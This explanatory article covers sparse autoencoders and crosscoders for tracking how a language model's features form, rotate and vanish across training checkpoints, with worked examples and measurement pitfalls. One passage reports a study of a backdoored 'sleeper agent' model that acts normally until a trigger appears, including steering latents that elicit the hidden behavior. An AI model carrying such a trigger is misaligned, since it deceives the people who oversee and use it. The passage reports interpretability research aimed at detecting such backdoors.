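# Sparse autoencoders for studying how features develop during neural network training

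## What a sparse autoencoder does and why it is applied during training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and people can often name what a direction responds to, such as legal citations or closing brackets. Since 2023 SAEs have been a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks compute by examining their internals. Most of that work studies finished models. Less of it applies SAEs to checkpoints, the copies of a network's weights that developers save at intervals during training, to find out when directions appear, how they change and which vanish.

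### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activations passed from layer to layer have 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small models often used in this literature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the current token ending a surname. Researchers usually assume that the network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation extends further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present.

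Looking for features in single neurons, which are the individual coordinates of the vector, mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2022, called superposition, and the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) is based on it. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a measurement along one then picks up part of another. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present in any one input.

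In the extreme case, two features share a single line. The first moves the activation to the right of zero, and the second moves it to the left. If the two almost never occur together, a ReLU (a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero) recovers the first, and a ReLU applied after flipping the activation's sign recovers the second. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features get rarer, while any linear formula leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

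Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Neurons that respond to unrelated things do not prove it, because perpendicular features that are not aligned with the neuron axes also produce such neurons. The assumption that features are directions is also an approximation. Some networks represent the days of the week around a circle in two dimensions. An SAE will still reconstruct such a circle from straight directions, and nothing in its output will show that this is the wrong format.

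### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, one can try to learn the directions by looking for a set that makes such sums possible. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give in *SAEBench*, an SAE has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

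$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The vector $z$ has one entry for each hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent, and there are usually many times more latents than dimensions in $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoder direction, the vector that a latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Together these directions form the dictionary. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of $z$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which pushes most entries to zero. Training usually holds every decoder direction at length 1. Without that constraint, the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every entry of $z$ and doubling the decoder directions, without making $z$ any sparser.

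Researchers judge the result first by how sparse it is and how well it reconstructs. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

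As a small example, a sparse autoencoder has two-dimensional activations and three latents, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, each encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder bias is zero. If the activation is (2, 0) and the first direction points the same way, their dot product is 2, and adding the bias gives the first latent a value of 1.5. The dot products for the other two latents are −1, which the bias lowers to −1.5 and the ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is therefore (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25.

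The SAE has found the right direction but underestimates the strength because of the penalty, an effect called shrinkage. If only the first latent is active, at strength $z_1$, the loss is $(2 - z_1)^2 + \lambda z_1$, which is smallest at $z_1 = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the minimum is at $z_1 = 1.5$, where the loss is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, while a perfect reconstruction has a loss of 2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the same calculation for a true value of 1, which the penalty halves.

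The negative bias can also keep a latent from firing on noise. Suppose a second activation, (0.3, 0), is only noise. With no bias, the first latent would fire at 0.3 and reconstruct the noise exactly. With a bias of −0.5, it stays inactive, leaving a squared error of 0.09. Every SAE has to balance keeping fewer latents active against reconstructing its input more accurately.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

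The L1 penalty is a proxy for the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Later designs control that number more directly.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. This removes the shrinkage that the penalty caused. However, an input with little structure gets as many latents as one with a lot. A variant called BatchTopK fixes the total over a batch of inputs and lets the number vary from one input to the next.

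JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. Moving a threshold slightly changes the loss on a single input only if a value crosses the threshold, so the gradient for the threshold is almost always zero. The average loss over many inputs does change, because a slightly higher threshold sets the latent to zero on inputs where it was only just active. This makes reconstruction somewhat worse but lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ for each of those inputs. Their method estimates the net effect on the loss from inputs whose values fall within a narrow window around the threshold.

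The table below shows the results of running the two activations from the worked example through each encoder. TopK and JumpReLU have no bias here, and the last three columns are averages over the two inputs.

| Encoder | First latent on (2, 0) | First latent on (0.3, 0) | L0 | Squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU, bias −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
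| TopK, k = 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.94 |

JumpReLU is as sparse as the biased ReLU but loses much less information, because its threshold determines whether a latent fires without changing how strongly it fires. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and latents from both were about equally interpretable.

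The choice also matters when comparing checkpoints, because the scale and structure of activations change as a network trains. A fixed $\lambda$ can therefore give a different L0 at each checkpoint, and a change in the number of active latents may come from the penalty. TopK keeps this number constant.

### What the latents mean, and how far to trust the scores

An SAE numbers the directions it finds but doesn't label what they represent. To interpret a latent, researchers usually start by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, use the top 25. This can mislead, because the strongest activations may be more consistent than the rest. Cunningham and colleagues plotted the full range of activations for one latent and found that the strongest were on apostrophes,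 while weaker ones also included other punctuation.

People can't read thousands of latents this way, so language models do most of the reading. A model writes a description of a latent from sample texts, then uses the description to predict where the latent will activate in new text. The automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the latent's actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues used a version in which the score is a correlation. A latent described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" received a high score.

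Both methods examine what makes a latent fire. Ablation tests how the network uses the latent. The researcher removes the latent's contribution from the activation and measures the change in the output. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe latent, the prediction that fell most was "s", as expected if the model uses the latent to complete "let's" or a possessive. This is stronger evidence than a description, because a latent can have a good description and still have no effect on the output.

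The summary scores can also mislead. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could keep one latent for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing. Shi and colleagues review a less artificial case, a synthetic test in which the experimenters mixed 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. Explained variance alone could not have revealed this failure. The failure is not universal, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting.

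A common way to test an SAE's fidelity is to replace the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse its predictions become. The loss recovered score puts the result on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%. Zeros are a very weak baseline, so an SAE can score high and still make the predictions much worse. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An SAE therefore gives a partial and approximate inventory of what a network represents, and this limitation applies to every study that uses SAEs to examine training.

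### Why a finished model is not enough

A finished model holds no record of the order in which its features formed, and it lacks any features that disappeared during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning by the researcher Naomi Saphra that someone who analyzes only the last checkpoint may misjudge a structure's function or origin.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, offer some direct evidence that history matters. They trained SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched latents across checkpoints by the inputs that activate them. Latents appeared and vanished about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Around 50 latents in each model stayed recognisable through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. The comparison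 group consisted of latents that occupied a similar position in the final model but had not lasted as long, so the final dictionary alone would not have separated the two groups. Removing the long-lived group from Pythia-410M raised the loss by 0.52 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error), against 0.14 for the comparison group. In Pythia-160M the figures were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping error ranges. Removing narrow latents from Pythia-410M raised the loss by 0.24 nats, more than removing the broad but short-lived comparison group, so breadth alone does not explain importance.

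Transitional structures are harder to document, and the best examples so far concern attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern: after "A B C A B", they make the model more likely to predict "C". Yin and Steinhardt found that some of them later turn into a different kind of head, which contributes most to the model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Someone who examined only the final model would have no reason to suspect that these heads had started as induction heads. In another case that Barez and colleagues review, suppressing an early pattern of attention to syntax delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows it. Because that experiment changed the training run itself, it gives stronger evidence that the ability depends on the earlier pattern than checkpoints alone,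 which show only the order in which the two appeared.

### What other instruments show across checkpoints

The loss curve is the easiest record of training to collect, but it can obscure when a model acquires particular abilities. Loss reflects many abilities acquired at different times, so it can fall smoothly even if each one arrives abruptly. In the models where Olsson and colleagues first studied induction heads, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' use of earlier context improved sharply over the same period, but the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

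Benchmark scores show which ability changed, but they can exaggerate how suddenly it changed. If a test accepts only exact answers, the score may jump even though the probability of the right answer rises steadily. Scores can also lag behind changes inside the network. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic sometimes stay near chance on unseen problems for a long time while the circuit that will eventually solve them is already developing.

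A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train with labels to read a chosen property from a network's activations. For a property someone can name in advance, a probe is usually a better tool than an SAE. Shi and colleagues report that probes on a chess-playing transformer identified board properties with a score of 0.98, while the best SAEs reached 0.48 on a comparable measure. But a probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and it can score well even on an untrained model. Probes on a randomly initialised chess model scored 0.89 on castling rights, because those rights correlate with the move number. An early checkpoint is close to random, so a high probe score there means little unless it is compared with the score on a randomly initialised model.

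Whole-layer similarity measures compare the activations of two checkpoints on the same inputs and summarize how alike they are in a single number. They can show when a layer stabilizes, and earlier research used them to show that layers stabilize at different rates. But a single number does not show which features changed, or whether a few changed completely or all changed slightly.

SAEs fill this gap because they need no labels and identify individual directions. Xu and colleagues used them to study Pythia-410M and described latents for single tokens as present from the start of training, with latents for broader concepts forming later. None of the other methods would have revealed this difference unless researchers were already looking for it.

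Applying SAEs during training is difficult because the directions move as the network trains, so a dictionary fits the checkpoint it was trained on but not necessarily others. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows this for the readout of Pythia-160M, the final matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into a score for each token. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Thirty-two separate SAEs, one per checkpoint, reconstructed their own checkpoints but had far more latents active at once, and latent 500 in one was unrelated to latent 500 in the next. Researchers therefore have to link the separate dictionaries or train a single shared one, called a crosscoder.

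### Which models have public checkpoints

This work requires developers to save and release checkpoints. The standard choice is Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI that range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They were trained on a public dataset, and each has 154 checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are larger and more recent. BLOOM, a multilingual family that the BigScience collaboration released in 2022, and the LLM360 project's Amber and Crystal models also have public intermediate checkpoints.

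*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied the order in which models acquire skills, using Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 checkpoints. It left out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. SAE studies, however, often use those same small models, since training a dictionary for each of many checkpoints takes a lot of compute.

Developers continue to release training checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with major intermediate checkpoints and one for each stage of post-training. Checkpoints from the end of each stage are useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, but they are too far apart for studying the first 1% of pretraining, where Stecher and colleagues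 found most of the turnover.

Most leading open-weight models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, are released as finished weights without pretraining checkpoints. An audit by Islam and Zaman (2026), *What Carries Forward?*, scored documentation and did not count checkpoints, but it found a similar lack of access to training code. None of the 27 open-weight releases it examined gave access to their training code. All 14 releases it classed as open-source or reproducible did, though such access was one of the criteria for that class.

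## How a feature is followed from one checkpoint to the next

A latent's index identifies it only within its own SAE, as the separate dictionaries for Pythia-160M showed. Swapping latents 512 and 700, along with their weights and biases, changes neither the reconstruction nor the sparsity penalty, so the index each direction gets is random, even in two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint. Researchers therefore need a rule for when two latents count as the same feature before they can report that a feature grew or vanished.

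Latents from two checkpoints can be counted as the same feature if they point in the same direction, or if they are active on the same inputs. The two rules give different results whenever a network keeps computing a feature but moves it to a new direction, which is common during pretraining. Researchers have used four designs: matching separate dictionaries, warm starting, applying one fixed dictionary, and training a crosscoder. Many of the differences between these designs come from how they treat a feature that has moved.

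### Matching separate dictionaries

The most direct approach is to train an SAE from scratch on each checkpoint, then look for matching latents. To match by direction, researchers compute the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. Chance matches are rare in high-dimensional spaces. In the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410M, the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.03 of zero. But matching by direction misses features that have rotated. If a latent for French text points along (1, 0) at one checkpoint and its counterpart points along (0, 1) at the next, their cosine is 0, even if both are active on the same sentences.

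Matching by activations avoids this problem. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) ran the same images through different checkpoints of an image-processing network and recorded how active each latent was on each image. They then compared latents between two checkpoints by Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranking of the values, so a general growth in activations doesn't affect the score. For each latent at one checkpoint, they took its highest correlation with any latent at the other.

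Taking the highest of many correlations makes chance matches more likely. With 10,000 unrelated candidates, the best correlation would be nearly 0.4 by chance if it were measured on 100 inputs, and about 0.04 on 10,000 inputs. Two latents can also have the same best match, and it's impossible to tell from the score alone whether two features merged or one of the matches is wrong.

A missing match is harder to interpret, because the feature may have disappeared from the network or one of the two SAEs may have failed to learn it. SAEs that start from different random weights learn partly different dictionaries even on identical activations, so some features will have no match even between checkpoints where the network hasn't changed.

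This design also takes a lot of compute, because every checkpoint needs a full SAE training run and comparing two dictionaries of 16,384 latents requires about 268 million similarity scores. But each dictionary is independent of the others, so finding the same feature in two of them is decent evidence that the network represented it at both checkpoints. This is harder to establish when one dictionary is derived from another.

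### Warm starting

Xu and colleagues train their SAEs in sequence, which avoids the need to match latents between them. The first SAE starts from random weights, and each later one starts from the previous SAE's weights and trains a little further on the new checkpoint's activations. A latent keeps its index throughout, so the researchers can trace it by looking up the same index in every SAE. The later SAEs can need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, and they can be trained while the language model is still training.

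The design assumes that activations move slowly enough for each latent to keep up with its feature. Xu and colleagues support this with a bound on how far a single training step can move an activation. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters up to the layer under study and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the gradient norm is at most $G$, one step of gradient descent moves the parameters by at most $\eta G$. If the layer is also $L$-Lipschitz in its parameters, meaning that moving them by some distance moves the activation by at most $L$ times that distance, then

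$$\|x_t - x_{t-1}\| \le L\,\|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\| \le \eta L G$$

A small enough learning rate therefore keeps the change in one step below any chosen limit. But saved checkpoints are many steps apart, and over $n$ steps the limits add up to $n\eta LG$. Most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. If one step could move an activation by at most 0.01, then 1,000 steps could move it by up to 10. The actual movement is probably much smaller because successive steps partly cancel, but the bound doesn't show this.

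The bound also applies only to plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam, which rescales the gradient before each step. Even if the activations barely change, further SAE training could still change what a latent responds to. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may deviate from their assumptions and use the bound mainly as motivation. Their experiments provide better support, since warm-started SAEs behaved much like conventionally trained ones and a separate check indicated that the convergence of features wasn't an artifact of the method.

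Warm starting handles new features poorly. Since every dictionary inherits its latents, a new feature can be recorded only if an existing latent comes to represent it. The latent keeps its index but changes meaning, so the history seems to show one feature turning into another, although the old feature may have disappeared and an unrelated one formed. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, consider warm starting ill-suited to detecting new features for this reason.

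A dictionary can also change because its training text changes. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate this effect from that of changes in the model. They studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They fine-tuned a dictionary for the original model along two paths. One introduced the sleeper agent's training text first and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. They then selected latents that rotated substantially both when the model changed and when the text changed, meaning that the cosine between a latent's directions before and after each change was below 0.7.

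This selected 169 of about 256,000 latents, and a language model flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behavior, the flagged share was 17%, compared with 3% of a random sample. The text alone was enough to rotate many of these latents. Steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations and observing the output, did separate the two cases. Only latents from the real sleeper agent could trigger the sleeper behavior. A study of checkpoints can remove much of the problem with text by using the same text for every checkpoint, but the researchers point to another possible error that would remain. If the whole space of activations rotates, every latent's direction changes even though the network still computes the same thing.

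### One dictionary for every checkpoint

In the third design, researchers train a single SAE, freeze it and apply it to the activations of every checkpoint. Each index always refers to the same dictionary direction, so features don't need to be matched between checkpoints. Once the SAE is trained, researchers only need to run its encoder.

The simplest method applies an SAE trained on one checkpoint, often the last, to the others. It can show when the directions in that SAE's dictionary first become readable, but it has no latents for features that disappeared before that checkpoint. It also makes a rotated feature look like a lost one. The small SAE in the previous section's example had three latents, with directions 120 degrees apart and a bias of −0.5. A feature of strength 2 along the first direction gives the first latent a value of 1.5. If the network turns the feature 60 degrees toward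 the second direction, the first two latents each have a value of 0.5. After another 60 degrees, the first is at 0 and the second is at 1.5. One latent has faded and another has emerged, although the network has represented a single feature at constant strength.

Järve and colleagues use this version alongside their separate SAEs. A low score from the fixed SAE may mean that the feature has rotated or split, and a low score from the separate SAEs may mean that one of them failed to learn it. They therefore keep the higher score, which helps them avoid declaring a feature gone when only one method fails to detect it. However, a false match under either method is then enough to make a feature look persistent.

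Du and colleagues instead train the SAE on activations pooled from all the checkpoints they want to compare. They apply this method to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. They first subtract the pool's mean from every activation and divide by a single overall scale, then train a TopK SAE on the result. They define a latent's drift as its average value at the final checkpoint minus its average in the original model. A latent's average can rise because it fires more often or more strongly, so they also record the share of inputs on which it fires to tell these apart.

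Pooling gives features that exist at only some checkpoints a chance of getting their own latents. But a feature present at one of 13 equally sampled checkpoints appears in at most a thirteenth of the pool, so the SAE may not learn a latent for it. The pooled dictionary may also contain several latents for a single feature whose direction rotates during training. Pooling therefore suits fine-tuning, where directions mostly stay the same, better than early pretraining. Reporting explained variance separately for each checkpoint shows whether the dictionary fits some of them badly, which would make the comparison unfair.

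### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for all checkpoints, but each latent can have a different direction at each checkpoint. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to compare layers and models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to 32 checkpoints of a single training run, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied it to pairs and triplets of checkpoints.

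The same input goes through every checkpoint $c$, giving one activation $x^c$ for each. The crosscoder combines these into a single set of latent values $z$ and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation separately:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c\,x^c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

$$\hat{x}^c = W_{\text{dec}}^c\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^c$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \|x^c - \hat{x}^c\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_c \|d_i^c\|_2$$

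Here $d_i^c$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^c$, the vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction at checkpoint $c$. Its length is the decoder norm.

A crosscoder can't fix its decoder vectors at length 1, as an ordinary SAE does, because the differences in their lengths show how strong a feature is at each checkpoint. Its penalty instead multiplies $z_i$ by the norms of the feature's decoder vectors, so shrinking $z_i$ and lengthening the vectors to match doesn't lower the penalty.

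Including the norms in the penalty also makes them informative. If a feature is absent from the first checkpoint but present later, any vector the latent adds at the first checkpoint worsens the reconstruction there and raises the penalty, so training pushes that vector's norm toward zero.

Because the loss adds up a latent's norms across checkpoints, it pushes small norms to zero, which produces latents that belong to some checkpoints and not others. An alternative is to treat the latent's vectors at all checkpoints as one long vector and penalize its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared norms. This pushes small norms toward zero much less. If a latent has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint and 0.1 at another, the second norm adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.005 to the length. Lindsey and colleagues prefer the square-root version when checkpoint-specific latents aren't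 of interest, because it gives a better balance of reconstruction and overall sparsity.

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across checkpoints if it is active on the same inputs, whatever its direction. This handles rotation well, but it assumes that those inputs don't change, because each latent has one value per input, shared by all checkpoints. If a feature responds only to "century" early in training and later to many words for periods of time, no single latent can describe both stages. The crosscoder has to split the feature across several latents or use one that fits both stages imperfectly.

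In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues simulated a version of this with two models whose features were active together on only some inputs. When the features were rarely active together, the crosscoder represented them as separate latents, each exclusive to one model. In a sequence of checkpoints, such a pair would look like one feature disappearing and another appearing.

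Ge and colleagues consider two other alignment errors. The crosscoder could merge unrelated features into one latent, but that latent would fire for both and add noise to the reconstruction, so training should discourage this. It could also split one feature across several latents, which would waste capacity. They occasionally observed such splitting among very active features, with similar latents firing on slightly different inputs.

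Crosscoders are large. Ge and colleagues trained one on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M with 98,304 latents. Each activation has 768 numbers, so the encoder and decoder together have about 4.8 billion weights, about 30 times as many as the language model. Thirty-two separate SAEs of that width would have just as many weights and take about as much compute to train. When Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with separate SAEs across 18 layers of one model, the crosscoder made better use of a fixed total number of latents but needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. Adding a checkpoint later also requires retraining the crosscoder, whereas a warm-started series of SAEs can continue from the last one.

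### Reading strength and direction

To compare a latent's strength across checkpoints, researchers often divide each decoder norm by the total, which gives the relative decoder norm:

$$r_i^c = \frac{\|d_i^c\|_2}{\sum_{c'} \|d_i^{c'}\|_2}$$

Suppose a latent has norms of 0.05, 0.6 and 1.0 at three checkpoints. Dividing each by their sum, 1.65, gives shares of 0.03, 0.36 and 0.61. The feature is almost absent at the first checkpoint, clearly present at the second and strongest at the third. A feature that is equally strong at every checkpoint has a share of 0.5 when there are two checkpoints and 0.33 when there are three, so a cutoff chosen for comparing two models doesn't apply to three. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same kind of share to several models and calls it a model attribution score.

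Shares can also hide what happened at a particular checkpoint. If the third norm in the example were 2.0 instead of 1.0, the second share would fall from 0.36 to 0.23, although nothing about the second checkpoint had changed. The history of one feature is easier to read from the norms themselves. Ge and colleagues plot them after scaling them so that each latent's largest norm is 1.

Decoder norms are also hard to compare across checkpoints, because activations can grow overall during training, and every decoder norm then grows with them. Lindsey and colleagues normalized each layer's activations before training their crosscoder so that all layers contributed comparably, and activations from different checkpoints need similar normalization.

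Papers also use different formulas under similar names. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare a base model with its chat-tuned version using

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

For norms of 0.6 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, this gives 0.7, while the chat model's share of their sum is 0.625. They call a latent "chat-only" if the value is at least 0.9, so a chat-only latent can still have a base norm up to a fifth of its chat norm.

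None of these numbers measures direction. Suppose the vectors with norms of 0.6 and 1.0 were (0.6, 0) and (0, 1.0). The norms would show steady growth, but the cosine between the vectors would be 0, meaning the feature had moved to an entirely new direction. Another latent's norm could fall to a tenth of its earlier value with no change in direction. A study therefore has to report both strength and rotation. Ge and colleagues found that most features turned sharply around step 1,000 of Pythia's training, which the norms alone would not have revealed.

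A low cosine may be noise when a vector's norm is small. A vector of length 0.05, for example, has little effect on the reconstruction, so training does little to constrain its direction. All the cosines fall together if the whole space rotates, so a latent's rotation is meaningful mainly in comparison with that of other latents.

Even a strong and stable latent may have no effect on the behavior under study. Bayazit and colleagues therefore replace the norms with a causal measure. Their tasks have a right and a wrong next token, such as a singular or plural verb. For each latent and checkpoint, they estimate how much setting the latent to zero would shift the model from the right token toward the wrong one. They call this the indirect effect, $\text{IE}^c$, and calculate each checkpoint's share of the total:

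$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

A latent with effects of 0.01, 0.12 and 0.07 at three checkpoints would have shares of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The measure covers only the chosen task, so it is narrower than the norms but more relevant to what the model does. One drawback is that it uses absolute values, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another has the same share at both.

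### Why shared features can look exclusive

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those specific to the base model, those specific to the fine-tuned model, and a much larger shared group. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own. Those specific to the fine-tuned model could plausibly represent concepts it learned during fine-tuning.

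Minder and colleagues found that the penalty can create such groups by itself. They describe two ways this happens. The first, Complete Shrinkage, is the same shrinkage that occurs in an ordinary SAE, but strong enough to reduce a latent's contribution to one model to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 0.4 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, and only one latent represents it. If the latent contributes an amount $s$ to the base reconstruction, the loss there is $(0.4 - s)^2 + \lambda s$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best contribution is zero, where the loss is 0.16, compared with 0.4 if the feature is fully included. In the chat model, the best contribution is 0.5. The latent's base norm is therefore zero, and it looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the feature at 40% of the chat model's strength.

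The second error, Latent Decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents the same concept with different latents in the two models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both. A single shared latent with a norm of 1 in each model adds a penalty of $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. Two exclusive latents, each with a norm of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, also add a total penalty of 2. The reconstruction is the same, so the loss is equal for the correct description and the misleading one.

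To find out how often these errors occur, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take the contribution that a supposedly chat-only latent makes in the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_n \|\beta\, z_n\, d^{\text{chat}} - x_n^{\text{base}}\|^2$$

where $n$ runs over inputs. They calculate $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Repeating the fit on what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct exposes Complete Shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction exposes Latent Decoupling.

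They applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed the test. Some chat-only and base-only latents came in pairs with a cosine similarity of 1, as Latent Decoupling would produce. Most chat-only latents passed in a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average number of active latents.

A causal experiment supported this result. The researchers added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, the higher-ranked half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a higher $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ did no better than the rest.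 Both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap when the researchers added all their latents, so they had captured about the same amount of chat behavior, but the norms identified the relevant latents only in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

These experiments compared finished models, but Complete Shrinkage could also distort estimates of when features appear during pretraining. Suppose a feature's strength grows evenly over five checkpoints, from 0.2 to 1.0. With $\lambda = 1$, the contributions are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The feature seems to appear at the third checkpoint, and its growth looks steeper than it was. Bayazit and colleagues use a penalty of this form, so a near-zero norm at an early checkpoint is weak evidence that a feature was absent. Ge and colleagues used linear probes to check whether norms track feature strength, a useful safeguard for any study that dates features this way.

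### Repairs

The simplest fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. This removes the penalty on decoder norms, so training no longer pushes small but useful norms to zero. It also makes Latent Decoupling wasteful, because BatchTopK limits the number of active latents in a batch, and two exclusive latents count twice towards that limit where a shared one counts once. Norms still fall at checkpoints where a feature is absent, because adding the feature there would make the reconstruction worse.

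Minder and colleagues tested BatchTopK only on the middle layers of small models. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about chat behavior as the crosscoder's latents did. Their method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to fire on different inputs, which matters for studying training. Latent Scaling checks the earlier activations for a feature's later direction, so it would classify a feature that had rotated by 90 degrees as new.

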